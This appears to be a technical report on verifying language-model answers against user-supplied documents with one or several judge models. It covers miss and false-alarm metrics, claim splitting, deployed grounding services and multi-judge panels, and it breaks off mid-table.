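# Checking a language model's answers against supplied documents with several judge models

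## What is being checked, and how a judge's mistakes are counted

Checking a language model's answers against source documents, the texts a user supplies, means deciding whether those documents support each statement the model made. The typical user has finished a conversation with a model about a specification, a manual or a contract, and wants to know which of its answers to rely on. A claim is any statement by the model that a source document could support or contradict. Checking every claim against a long contract by hand is slow, so users give the work to a second model, called a judge, which compares each claim with the documents and returns a verdict of supported or unsupported. Researchers study much the same task under the names groundedness, faithfulness and hallucination detection.

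*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) defines the check as a function M(D, c), which returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. With several documents, the claim gets the highest of the separate verdicts, so one supporting document is enough. This is a risk for a user who supplies both the old and the new version of a contract, because a claim that only the old version supports is counted as supported. A 0 can mean either that the document contradicts the claim or that it does not address it. *MiniCheck* merges these two cases because outright contradictions are rare in its test data, so scores on that data do not distinguish them either.

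A claim can also fail when most of its parts are right. In one example from *MiniCheck*, a model summarises a broadcast interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disputes only the part about labour and agrees about the weather. Three of the sentence's four facts hold, but the sentence counts as unsupported. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) similarly instructs the judge to fail a claim if any materially important part of it is missing from the evidence, contradicted, wrong in a number or date, too broad or embellished. The word "materially" leaves the judge some discretion, which is likely to cause many disagreements between judges.

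### Support and truth

Whether a claim is supported depends on the supplied text, not on whether the claim is true. Suppose a printer's manual gives the tray capacity as 250 sheets, but the tray holds 200. A model that answers "250 sheets" has made a supported claim that is false. If the model adds that A4 paper is 210 millimetres wide, which the manual doesn't mention, that claim is true but unsupported. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy with respect to a given text and accuracy with respect to the world as separate problems, and measures only the first.

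Researchers differ on how to treat a claim that is true but not supported by the source. Under the strict convention, which do Rosario and Atef follow, it counts as unsupported. The annotators of FaithBench, a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, used a separate label, "Benign", for information that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original FaithBench evaluation grouped benign cases with the consistent summaries, but it leaves them out as too ambiguous. The strict convention is the sensible one for checking answers against a contract, because the check should catch an answer that includes a clause found in most contracts of the kind but not in this one.

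### How often models add unsupported content

A language model that has been given a document can still make claims the document doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a public leaderboard of how often this happens. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and instructs it to summarise each one using only the passage. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes refusals to summarise from the count.

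*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites the table of 22 October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vectara also found higher rates on longer articles and on more complex ones. Its example of complex text is a page from a processor's technical reference manual, which is close to what many users of a checking pipeline will supply.

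These rates are shares of summaries, and the share of claims with errors is much lower. If each summary made ten claims and errors were independent, a rate of 12.1% of summaries would correspond to about 1.3% of claims. Real errors cluster and summaries vary in length, so this conversion is only right to an order of magnitude. A judge model also produced the rates. When Tamber and colleagues tested an open version of HHEM on whole summaries from four human-labelled collections, it averaged 65.8% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may do better.

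### Misses, false alarms and the scores built from them

A judge makes a mistake when it passes an unsupported claim, which is a miss, or flags a supported one, which is a false alarm. Every score in this field combines these two kinds of mistakes in some way.

For example, one or more conversations might contain 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. A judge that misses 20% of unsupported claims and raises false alarms on 10% of supported ones would catch 40 of the 50 and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 supported claims. The user would receive 135 flags, 40 of them correct.

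| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all unsupported claims | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all supported claims | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% |
| Precision of flags | unsupported claims flagged ÷ all flags | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |
| Precision of passes | supported claims passed ÷ all passes | 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all claims | 895 ÷ 1,000 = 89.5% |
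| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed | (80% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 85% |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim | (0.43 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 0.69 |

For either kind of claim, F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the precision of the verdict and R is the share of those claims that receive that verdict. For unsupported claims, P is 30% and R is 80%, so F1 is 0.43.

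Seven in ten of the flags here are wrong, even though most people would call this judge good, because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nineteen to one. If p is the unsupported share of claims, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the precision of the flags is p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]. In the next table, m and f stay the same and only p changes.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Misses | Passed claims that are unsupported |
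|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 220 | 254 | 69% | 44 | 5.9% |
| 500 | 450 | 89% | 100 | 18% |
| 760 | 632 | 96% | 152 | 41% |

Balanced accuracy is 85% in every row. This makes it useful for comparing test sets with different mixes, but it also means that balanced accuracy doesn't show how much of the flagged material will be worth reading. When unsupported claims are rare, reducing false alarms helps the reader most. At 50 unsupported claims per 1,000, halving the false-alarm rate raises the precision of the flags from 30% to 46%, whereas halving the miss rate raises it only to 32%. The same arithmetic applies to any leaderboard that reports the share of answers a judge flags. Our judge would report 13.5% on material where the true figure is 5%, and 10% on material with no errors.

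Plain accuracy is the worst of these measures. In the example, a judge that passed everything would be 95% accurate without catching anything unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues found a judge close to this when they tried seven prompts on each of three models, using 402 whole, human-labelled answers, most of them fully supported by the documents. With one prompt, GPT-4o was 84.7% accurate but passed 93.6% of the unsupported answers. With another, it was less accurate, at 80.5%, but passed only 32.3% of them.

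To avoid this problem, Jacovi and colleagues chose their prompts by macro-F1. But macro-F1 has its own bias. It depends partly on precision, so it penalizes false alarms heavily when unsupported answers are rare. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this led them to choose a prompt with 45.2% misses and 11.3% false alarms over one with 21.0% misses and 22.4% false alarms. The rejected prompt has the higher balanced accuracy, at about 78% compared with 72% for the chosen one. Neither measure is wrong, but they weight misses and false alarms differently, and a user who adopts a published "best prompt" also adopts the weighting used to choose it.

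Sources disagree about how to weigh misses against false alarms. For do Rosario and Atef, a miss is the more serious error, because it lets an invented claim go out as approved, while a false alarm leads to a retry or a hedge. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checking engine, stress that false alarms take up experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. In the 1,000-claim example there are 95 false alarms and 10 misses, so the misses do more total harm only if one miss is more than 9.5 times as harmful as one false alarm. That is surely true for a drug dose or a liability clause, but it may well not be for the minutes of a meeting.

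Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, so judges with similar scores can differ widely in how many unsupported claims they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Do Rosario and Atef compared a frontier language model with a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The two came within 0.6 points of each other on balanced accuracy, but the decision model missed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and the language model missed 14.1%. Two of the judges that Hobbs and Hinson tested were a point apart on balanced accuracy. At their error rates, one would produce about 16 misses and 100 false alarms in the 1,000-claim example, and the other about 10 misses and 193 false alarms.

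The original papers differ in what they call a "positive". For Jacovi and colleagues, it is a fully supported answer, so their false-positive rate is a miss rate. Hobbs and Hinson likewise use "true-positive rate" for the share of supported claims that a checker keeps. *MiniCheck* labels supported claims 1, but the call in its introduction for "a low false positive rate, as most generated statements are correct" makes sense only if a positive is a flagged error. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but the false-positive and false-negative rates swap, so the rest of this report uses "miss" and "false alarm" instead.

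### LLM-AggreFact

Much of the evidence on judges comes from one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced with ten existing datasets and which now has eleven. Each item contains a document, a claim and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The human verdicts also contain errors. The test portion has 29,320 claims, of which 22% are unsupported, according to Hobbs and Hinson. The unsupported share ranges from 8% in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers and summaries, to about 76% in FactCheck-GPT and REVEAL. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy within each dataset and takes the unweighted mean of the eleven scores.

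The plain mean gives RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 claims, more than half of the total, the same weight as WiCE, a set of 358 claims from Wikipedia. One of the datasets of news summaries has 57 unsupported claims, and each of them moves the overall score by about 0.08 points, some 265 times as much as a supported claim in RAGTruth. On their sample of 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef obtained 73.3% for the decision model by the leaderboard's method and 79.3% by pooling all the claims. Hobbs and Hinson put the 95% interval around their score at about two points wide, even on the full test set, so a lead of half a point is very weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

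The benchmark's task is similar in form to the user's, but its documents are less similar. They are mostly news, meetings, interviews and web text, and only 12% of the claims come with a document of 800 words or more, a length that is short for a contract and very short for a manual. A miss rate measured on the benchmark may therefore carry over to specifications roughly or not at all. The benchmark also has far more unsupported claims than a good model's answers are likely to contain, so the precision of the flags certainly will not carry over.

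### Three designs

People who build such checks defend three arrangements. A panel gives the same claim to several judges from different developers and combines their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues use three judges to dilute the bias of any one model, including its tendency to favour its own output. A single strong judge checks every claim alone, on the view that adding weaker models to the best available one improves the results little. Escalation gives every claim to a cheap judge first, then sends only the claims with uncertain verdicts to a stronger, more expensive judge. Do Rosario and Atef built this arrangement from their two models.

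## How a verification pipeline works, from conversation to verdict

In all three designs, much of the work comes before any judge gives a verdict. A program first breaks the finished conversation into separate claims and finds the passages in the source documents that bear on each one. It then asks the judge or judges a question and reports the answers.

This section uses one invented example for all the steps. A programmer is writing software that uses a web service whose specification contains the line "100 requests per minute per key; retries count towards the limit". A key is the string of characters that identifies a customer's program to the service, and a retry is a request sent again after a failure. The programmer asks a model about the rate limit, and the model answers: "Good question! The limit is 100 per minute. Retries are free, and old keys still work." The statement about the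 limit leaves out "per key", the specification contradicts the statement about retries, and the specification doesn't cover old keys.

### From conversation to claims

The program splits the conversation into turns and labels each with its author. It sends only the model's turns for checking, but keeps the programmer's turns as context because an answer often makes no sense without its question.

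The model's text then has to become a list of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, do this with a method named Claimify, in which a language model takes each sentence through three stages. The selection stage removes whatever nobody could verify, so "Good question!" goes. The disambiguation stage looks for wording with more than one reading and asks whether the question and the neighbouring sentences settle it. "Free" is a case in point, since it could mean that retries cost no money or that they don't count towards the limit. The programmer asked about the rate limit, so most readers would choose the second reading. In the decomposition stage the model splits the sentence into claims that can stand alone, and puts whatever it inferred from the context in square brackets. The example yields:

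- The [service's rate] limit is 100 [requests] per minute.
- Retries are free [and do not count towards the rate limit].
- Old keys still work [with the service].

If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the clear parts. A contract check should still show the user that sentence, marked as unchecked.

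Other systems use a single prompt to write the claims. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarisation, instructs a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write each claim as a complete sentence with one fact, replace pronouns with nouns, and keep all factual content. A stronger model, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash, then checks the claims in batches.

A rewritten claim can leave out too much context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it may fail the check because Smith opposes regulation in some other field. People disagree about how much context is enough, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking the claim both as written and with all the available context added. They count the missing context as harmful only if the verdict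 changes.

*CREDENCE* (2026), which studies how to repair bad splits, has an example closer to technical documents: "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." A model splits this into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". The second claim no longer includes a time, and counting the names and numbers in the original won't reveal the loss, because the time still appears in the first claim. The split also drops "because", so both claims could be true even if the website went offline for some other reason. To prevent this, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have the model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, before splitting it.

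Rewriting can also add facts that weren't in the answer. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a splitter that turns a false statement into the true one that Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949. The judge passes the corrected claim, and the error in the original answer goes unrecorded. In our example, a splitter that had read the specification might write "100 requests per minute per key", so it is safer to keep the source documents away from the splitter. Huang's remedy is to check that the original text supports every claim, that the claims together cover the original, and that they don't repeat one another.

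### From claims to a report

The program next searches for passages relevant to each claim, unless the specification is short enough to show in full (a later section covers how much to show). For the claims about the limit and retries, it finds the line quoted above. For the claim about old keys, it might return a paragraph on how to create a key, which is related but doesn't support or contradict the claim. Showing that the specification doesn't address a claim is harder than showing that it contradicts one. One line is enough to refute the claim about retries, but the conclusion that the specification does not address old keys is only as reliable as the search that found nothing about them.

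Each judge then receives the claim and the passages, and answers a closed question (one with a fixed set of answers): does the text support the claim, contradict it, or not address it? In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) use much narrower questions. They test voice agents that handle calls about electricity bills, using a language model to check the finished transcript and the log of the agent's actions against written requirements. Each check specifies the value to look for, the tolerance, the topic and the part of the call where the evidence must be. Checks can also depend on order, since an agent must quote a payment arrangement before creating it. On 744 checks, the better of two models agreed with a checker written in ordinary code 99.1% of the time. Where either model and the code disagreed, a review found the model right 7 times and the code 8 times. The 99.1%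 therefore measures agreement between two fallible methods, on checks where people had already decided what to look for and where. A judge has more to interpret when a claim comes from free conversation, so its error rate will probably be higher.

Judges are likely to disagree on the claim about the limit. A lenient judge finds "100 requests per minute" in the specification and passes the claim. A strict judge, following an instruction like Rosario and Atef's to fail claims that are too broad, fails it because the limit applies to each key. The difference matters in practice because a programmer with five keys would wrongly believe that the keys share 100 requests per minute, when each key has its own 100.

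With one judge, its verdict stands. With a panel, some rule combines the verdicts, and a simple majority will do for now. A report on three judges might look like this:

| Claim | Verdicts | Result | Passage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 100 requests per minute | 1 supported, 2 unsupported | Flagged: omits "per key" | "100 requests per minute per key" |
| Retries do not count towards the limit | 3 contradicted | Flagged: contradicted | "retries count towards the limit" |
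| Old keys still work | 3 not addressed | Flagged: no support found | Nearest passage, on creating keys |

The report should include the cited passage because a judge can reach the right verdict while citing text that doesn't support it. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) measured how often the passage a model cites for a "supports" verdict entails the claim. On one collection of claims with retrieved evidence, Llama 3.1 8B got 67.4% of verdicts right, but only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts cited a passage that entailed the claim, according to a separate entailment model. A reader who sees the passage can catch most such cases in a few seconds.

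### A deployed judge

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that performs several of these steps in one call. The customer sends an answer of up to 4,096 tokens and up to 200 "facts", pieces of source text of up to 10,000 characters each. Each fact can include attributes such as a title or author. The customer also sets a citation threshold between 0 and 1 (0.6 by default), and a higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. Google puts the response time at under half a second, fast enough to check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

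The service returns an overall support score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of claims that the facts support. For each claim, it also returns the position in the answer, the supporting passages and, on request, a score. Another field shows whether the claim needed checking, and is false for a sentence like "Here is what I found".

The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as unsupported. In one of Google's samples, the answer states that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Winslet did star in it, but the sentence about the cast gets no citation, and the answer scores 0.54. Our programmer would see "Retries are free, and old keys still work" marked as one unsupported claim. The documented output has no field that distinguishes a claim the documents contradict from one they don't address,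 so the programmer would not learn that the specification contradicts half of the sentence.

Another sample shows why the passages matter. The sentence being checked says that *Titanic* came out in 1997, which is correct, and one of the two supplied facts gives the release date. The sample response instead cites the other fact, which describes the ship's sinking in 1912 and doesn't mention the release date. This may only be a slip in preparing the documentation, but a reader couldn't detect it from the score of 0.99 alone.

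The service takes a single answer as input. The groundedness judge in Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* likewise takes the inputs and outputs of a single exchange. Databricks lists seven separate judges for whole conversations, which assess things such as the user's frustration and whether the assistant remembers what it learned earlier, but none of them checks groundedness. To check a whole conversation for groundedness, a user of either product has to write their own loop over the turns.

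### How finely to split an answer

Google's one-claim-per-sentence rule is coarser than much of the research. The finer practice goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Min and colleagues asked models to write biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A single verdict on a mixed sentence would either hide an error or reject correct facts. Min and colleagues broke the text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. They defined a model's score as the share of these facts that were supported, averaged over the answers it gave. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on this measure.

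*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for questions about financial documents, also splits answers, because an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in an otherwise well-supported answer. This is a good argument for showing the user separate verdicts, but early evidence on whether splitting also makes the verdicts more accurate was discouraging. *MiniCheck* found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it split the claims of its benchmark into two to four facts each, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some of the questions led the model to side issues.

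*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) found a large advantage for splitting conversation turns into claims. On 2,229 turns of dialogue about Wikipedia topics, DeepSeek-V3 classified 81.7% of turns correctly when it worked claim by claim and 55.5% when it judged each turn whole. But only the claim-by-claim prompts included worked examples. Without them, the claim-by-claim figure was 70.2%, so the examples accounted for a good part of the lead.

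Zhang (2026) controlled the comparison better in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, using the same judges, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. In a single call, each judge read a reference text and an answer, then reached a verdict either by listing and checking the answer's claims or by applying a short rubric to the whole answer. Three of the judges also did the reverse, splitting the reference into parts and checking whether the answer covered each one. Every test had 400 answers, half of them exact copies of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other half were common misconceptions that contradict the reference, and in ASQA they were correct but incomplete.

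| Judge | TruthfulQA, answer split | TruthfulQA, whole | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, whole | ASQA, reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer does badly in the ASQA columns, which count a judge as wrong if it accepts an answer that is true but incomplete. A judge that checks such an answer claim by claim finds no errors, and nothing prompts it to look for what is missing. The TruthfulQA columns are closer to the task of checking whether a model's statements have support. There, splitting was slightly better for all four judges, though the difference for Opus and GPT-4.1 was within chance. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers without penalizing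 omissions, splitting did better by one or two answers for each of the three judges compared.

Splitting does more harm when it follows a rigid template. Dey and Collomosse had models of 4 to 9 billion parameters sort each claim into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and check each slot separately. On 1,000 short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checked alone, a slot such as "in 1997" can match evidence about a different event that year. Having the model recheck the full claim against the evidence before giving its verdict raised Gemma's accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the template had lowered accuracy, this step recovered 53.2% of the loss. These are small models, and *MiniCheck*'s result for GPT-4 suggests that splitting harms stronger judges less.

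The number of claims also affects accuracy. Magomere and colleagues compared several splitters on answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, using the same small judge throughout and counting a text as supported only if every claim in it passed. On spans of several sentences from ChatGPT, the FActScore prompt produced 17.6 claims per span and 61.6% balanced accuracy. A prompt that extracts only verifiable claims, run on the same model, produced 5.8 claims and 73.7%. Part of the gap arises because each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 26% of fully supported spans with six claims and 60% of those with eighteen. Splitting too little can also hurt performance. A method that averaged 1.7 claims per text across all six test settings scored 5.8 points of macro-F1 below their own trained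 splitter, which averaged 8.1 claims.

When a pipeline splits a text into claims, each claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 sub-claims. People marked the relevant evidence for each sub-claim and gave the sub-claim a verdict. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.564 without any splitting, and 0.627 when given the sub-claims, their human verdicts and the evidence for each. When each sub-claim was followed by all of the rumour's evidence instead, the model scored 0.587, and that gain over no splitting was too small to distinguish from chance.

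Much of the improvement depended on the human verdicts, though. With matched evidence but no verdicts, the score was 0.549, lower than without splitting. When Qwen supplied its own verdicts on the sub-claims, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and only 0.434 with repeated evidence. Errors on the sub-claims therefore carried over into the verdict on the whole claim, and far more did so when the evidence was an undivided block. A user who wants a separate verdict on each claim doesn't need to combine verdicts, but still needs the right passage beside each claim.

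*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed and found no published criterion that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". A pipeline should split an answer only as far as the user needs to see which statement fails, and should show the judge the original sentence next to each claim. For example, "retries are free" and "old keys still work" should get separate verdicts because one could be true without the other, but "100 requests" and "per minute" should stay together.

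Some answers, such as code, are better judged whole than claim by claim. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, verifies individual claims in answers about law, medicine and research, but it judges code answers, which usually lack citations, as a whole. If the model had given the programmer a function that waits after every hundredth request and ignores retries, the function would contain the same error about retries, but no sentence that states it.

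### What a conversation adds

Claims in a conversation often depend on earlier turns. In *WildClaims* (2025), which extracts claims from real conversations with chatbots, "It was released in 2010" can be checked only with the earlier turns, which identify "it" as the first iPad. When Lewis and colleagues gave the extraction step only the current turn, accuracy on the Wikipedia dialogues fell from 81.7% to 77.2%.

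Earlier turns help a judge understand a claim, but they are poor evidence for it. Lewis and colleagues keep a store of claims that passed in earlier turns and let the judge use them as support later. This keeps the judge from rejecting a few claims that rest on something already established, but it also lets an unsupported claim that passes once support later ones. Removing the store left accuracy on these dialogues unchanged at 81.7%, so a user who cares about the documents loses little by accepting only them as support.

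The judge needs to see any facts that the user supplied, labelled as the user's. Suppose the programmer mentions having three keys, and the model replies that this allows 300 requests per minute. The number 300 appears nowhere in the specification, so a judge that reads only the specification may flag a correct answer. Meyer and colleagues treat user-supplied facts similarly in their billing calls, where an agent that repeats a fact the caller supplied has not disclosed anything. The judge should accept the user's word only for facts about the user's own situation. If the programmer writes "since retries are free" and the model agrees, the model has made a claim about the specification, and the judge should check it.

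Checking the 300 also requires multiplication, which ordinary software does more reliably than a judge. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver for the arithmetic in financial claims. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

Models also change their answers. If the programmer asks "Are you sure about retries?" and the model replies that they do count after all, the conversation contains one contradicted claim and one supported claim on the same subject. The programmer may already have written code based on the earlier answer, so the report should keep both claims and note that the model withdrew the first. Keeping only the latest statement saves space, but it would hide the correct answer from the user if the model was right at first and changed its answer under pressure.

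To link the two statements, the pipeline has to detect that they clash, which is hard to do from isolated claims. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 dialogues, in half of which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn. With GPT-5 as the judge, the F1 score for finding the contradictions was 24.9% when the judge was given only claims and 86.1% when it was also given the dialogue. For example, if one claim places the assistant's brother in the city and another places him elsewhere, they could be about two brothers, and the judge needs the conversation to tell. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 89.1%, when it judged the reply as a whole. A clash shows only that the two statements can't both be right, so the pipeline has to use the documents to decide between them.

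Much of a conversation needs no support. Lewis and colleagues had people label 227 turns, and 249 of the 888 claims in them were opinions, personal remarks or admissions of not knowing. Those dialogues are chatty, and a conversation about a specification will have fewer such claims. A judge that must answer "supported" or "unsupported" will flag all of them, so the pipeline needs a category for claims that require no check. A statement like "The specification doesn't mention old keys" should stay out of that category, even though it sounds like a model declining to answer. It is a claim about the document, and a single paragraph on old keys would refute it.

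### What a specification adds

In many specifications, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a reader may set aside for good reason. If a model changes "should" to "must" in "clients should wait one second before retrying", it changes the rule but keeps every name and number. Checks for dropped names, dates and figures, like the one in *CREDENCE*, will miss this change, and so will a judge that matches passages by topic. The extraction prompt should therefore tell the model to copy such words exactly, and the question to the judge should mention them.

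Exceptions cause trouble because they often appear far from the rule. Suppose the specification contains the sentence "Requests to the search function are limited to 10 per minute" thirty pages after the general rate limit. A judge that sees only the general limit will pass the claim that search allows 100, and the citation will look perfect. Dey and Collomosse use the term "undercutter" for support that holds locally but is defeated by missing conditions or other context. They don't expect their re-checking step to fix this, because it can't use text that wasn't retrieved. Searching again, this time for exceptions to the retrieved rule, would help more.

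To check for a dropped condition, like "per key" in our example, a judge needs something like Zhang's reverse procedure. It lists the conditions in the passage ("per minute", "per key" and "retries count") and checks which ones the claim preserves. As a strict test, this would flag nearly every short answer. When Zhang tried it on answers that models had written freely, the judges accepted only 16% to 38% of the answers meant to count as complete. The omissions are therefore more useful as a note beside the verdict. *SoK* similarly distinguishes unsound claims from claims that are sound but misleading because readers infer more from them than the evidence supports. "The limit is 100 per minute" can be unsound or just misleading, depending on whether the programmer has one key or five.

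Claim splitting assumes that the supplied documents do not contradict each other. Min and colleagues state this assumption for their score, and it is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies. But suppose the programmer uploads this year's specification together with last year's, which had a limit of 60 requests and free retries. As with the old and new contracts earlier, "retries are free" may pass on the old text alone. Splitting makes this worse because it can pass a statement that mixes the two versions. "You get 100 requests, and retries are free" takes its number from the new version and its retry rule from the old one. Each half passes, although neither version allowed both. Dey and Collomosse call this failure "aggregation" and add a separate verification step to catch it.

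The remedy is to label every passage with its version and ask about one version at a time. Google's service accepts such labels as attributes of its facts, and the documentation suggests that they affect the result. For example, a text with Wikipedia listed as its author supports the claim that Toronto is the capital of Ontario according to Wikipedia more strongly than the claim that it is the capital according to the government of Ontario. By analogy, "under the 2026 specification, retries are free" should fail against the 2025 text. The user still has to decide which version applies, and the pipeline should ask before it checks anything.

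## The case for several judges from different developers

A model that judges its own answer may favour its own text, and it may misread the documents the same way twice. For example, a model that wrote "retries are free" despite being given the line "retries count towards the limit" could easily approve its own claim. The judge should therefore be a different model, preferably from a different developer. But any single outside judge has its own biases, so several judges should vote so that no one bias decides the verdict.

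*MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that work with images, applies the first half of this argument. Its pipeline rewrites text with a Llama model and verifies the result with a Qwen model, on the grounds that judges prefer their own outputs and those of related models. It uses only one verifier, although it cites the 2024 study that introduced panels.

### The 2024 panel study

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere (the researchers' employer), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge scored an answer without seeing the others' scores. A program then combined the scores by taking a vote on right-or-wrong verdicts and averaging ratings from 1 to 5.

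In the main test, a judge was given a question, a reference answer from a human annotator and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Verga and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, (p − e) ÷ (1 − e), where p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

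| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost seven to eight times less. But Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three, and the panel's kappa was never more than 0.014 above that of its best member, so most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's weakness on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using background knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

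The panel did perform more consistently, coming first or second on every set, while the best single judge changed from one set to the next. Its scores for different models also strayed less from human scores on multi-step questions, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one of these sets, each model used as a judge received its most inflated score from itself. These benefits matter for ranking models, but they are weaker evidence about checking claims against a contract, because a judge with a short reference answer has very little to read or interpret.

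### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard uses the best-known panel of judges for checking answers against supplied documents. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average), a request written by a person and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, so they are closer than LLM-AggreFact's news and meetings to the manuals and contracts a user might supply. Each judge gives one verdict on the whole answer and fails it if any claim lacks support.

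Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, each with the prompt that had the best macro-F1 on the 402 human-labelled answers. A judge's score for a model is the share of that model's answers that the judge passes, and the leaderboard averages the three scores.

A model could score well on this measure by saying very little. Suppose a user asks for the main advantages and drawbacks of wind energy in a long report, and the model replies that wind is clean but has some challenges. The document supports everything in this answer, but the answer is too vague to be useful. Jacovi and colleagues therefore had the same three models judge whether each answer addressed the request, and counted an answer as inaccurate if all three judged that it failed to do so. This lowered the scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

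Version 2 of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025), keeps the same prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The team chose them after testing candidates on 320 human-labelled answers. The table gives the error rates of all five judges chosen across both versions. The version 2 rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

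| Version | Judge | Unsupported answers passed (misses) | Supported answers flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
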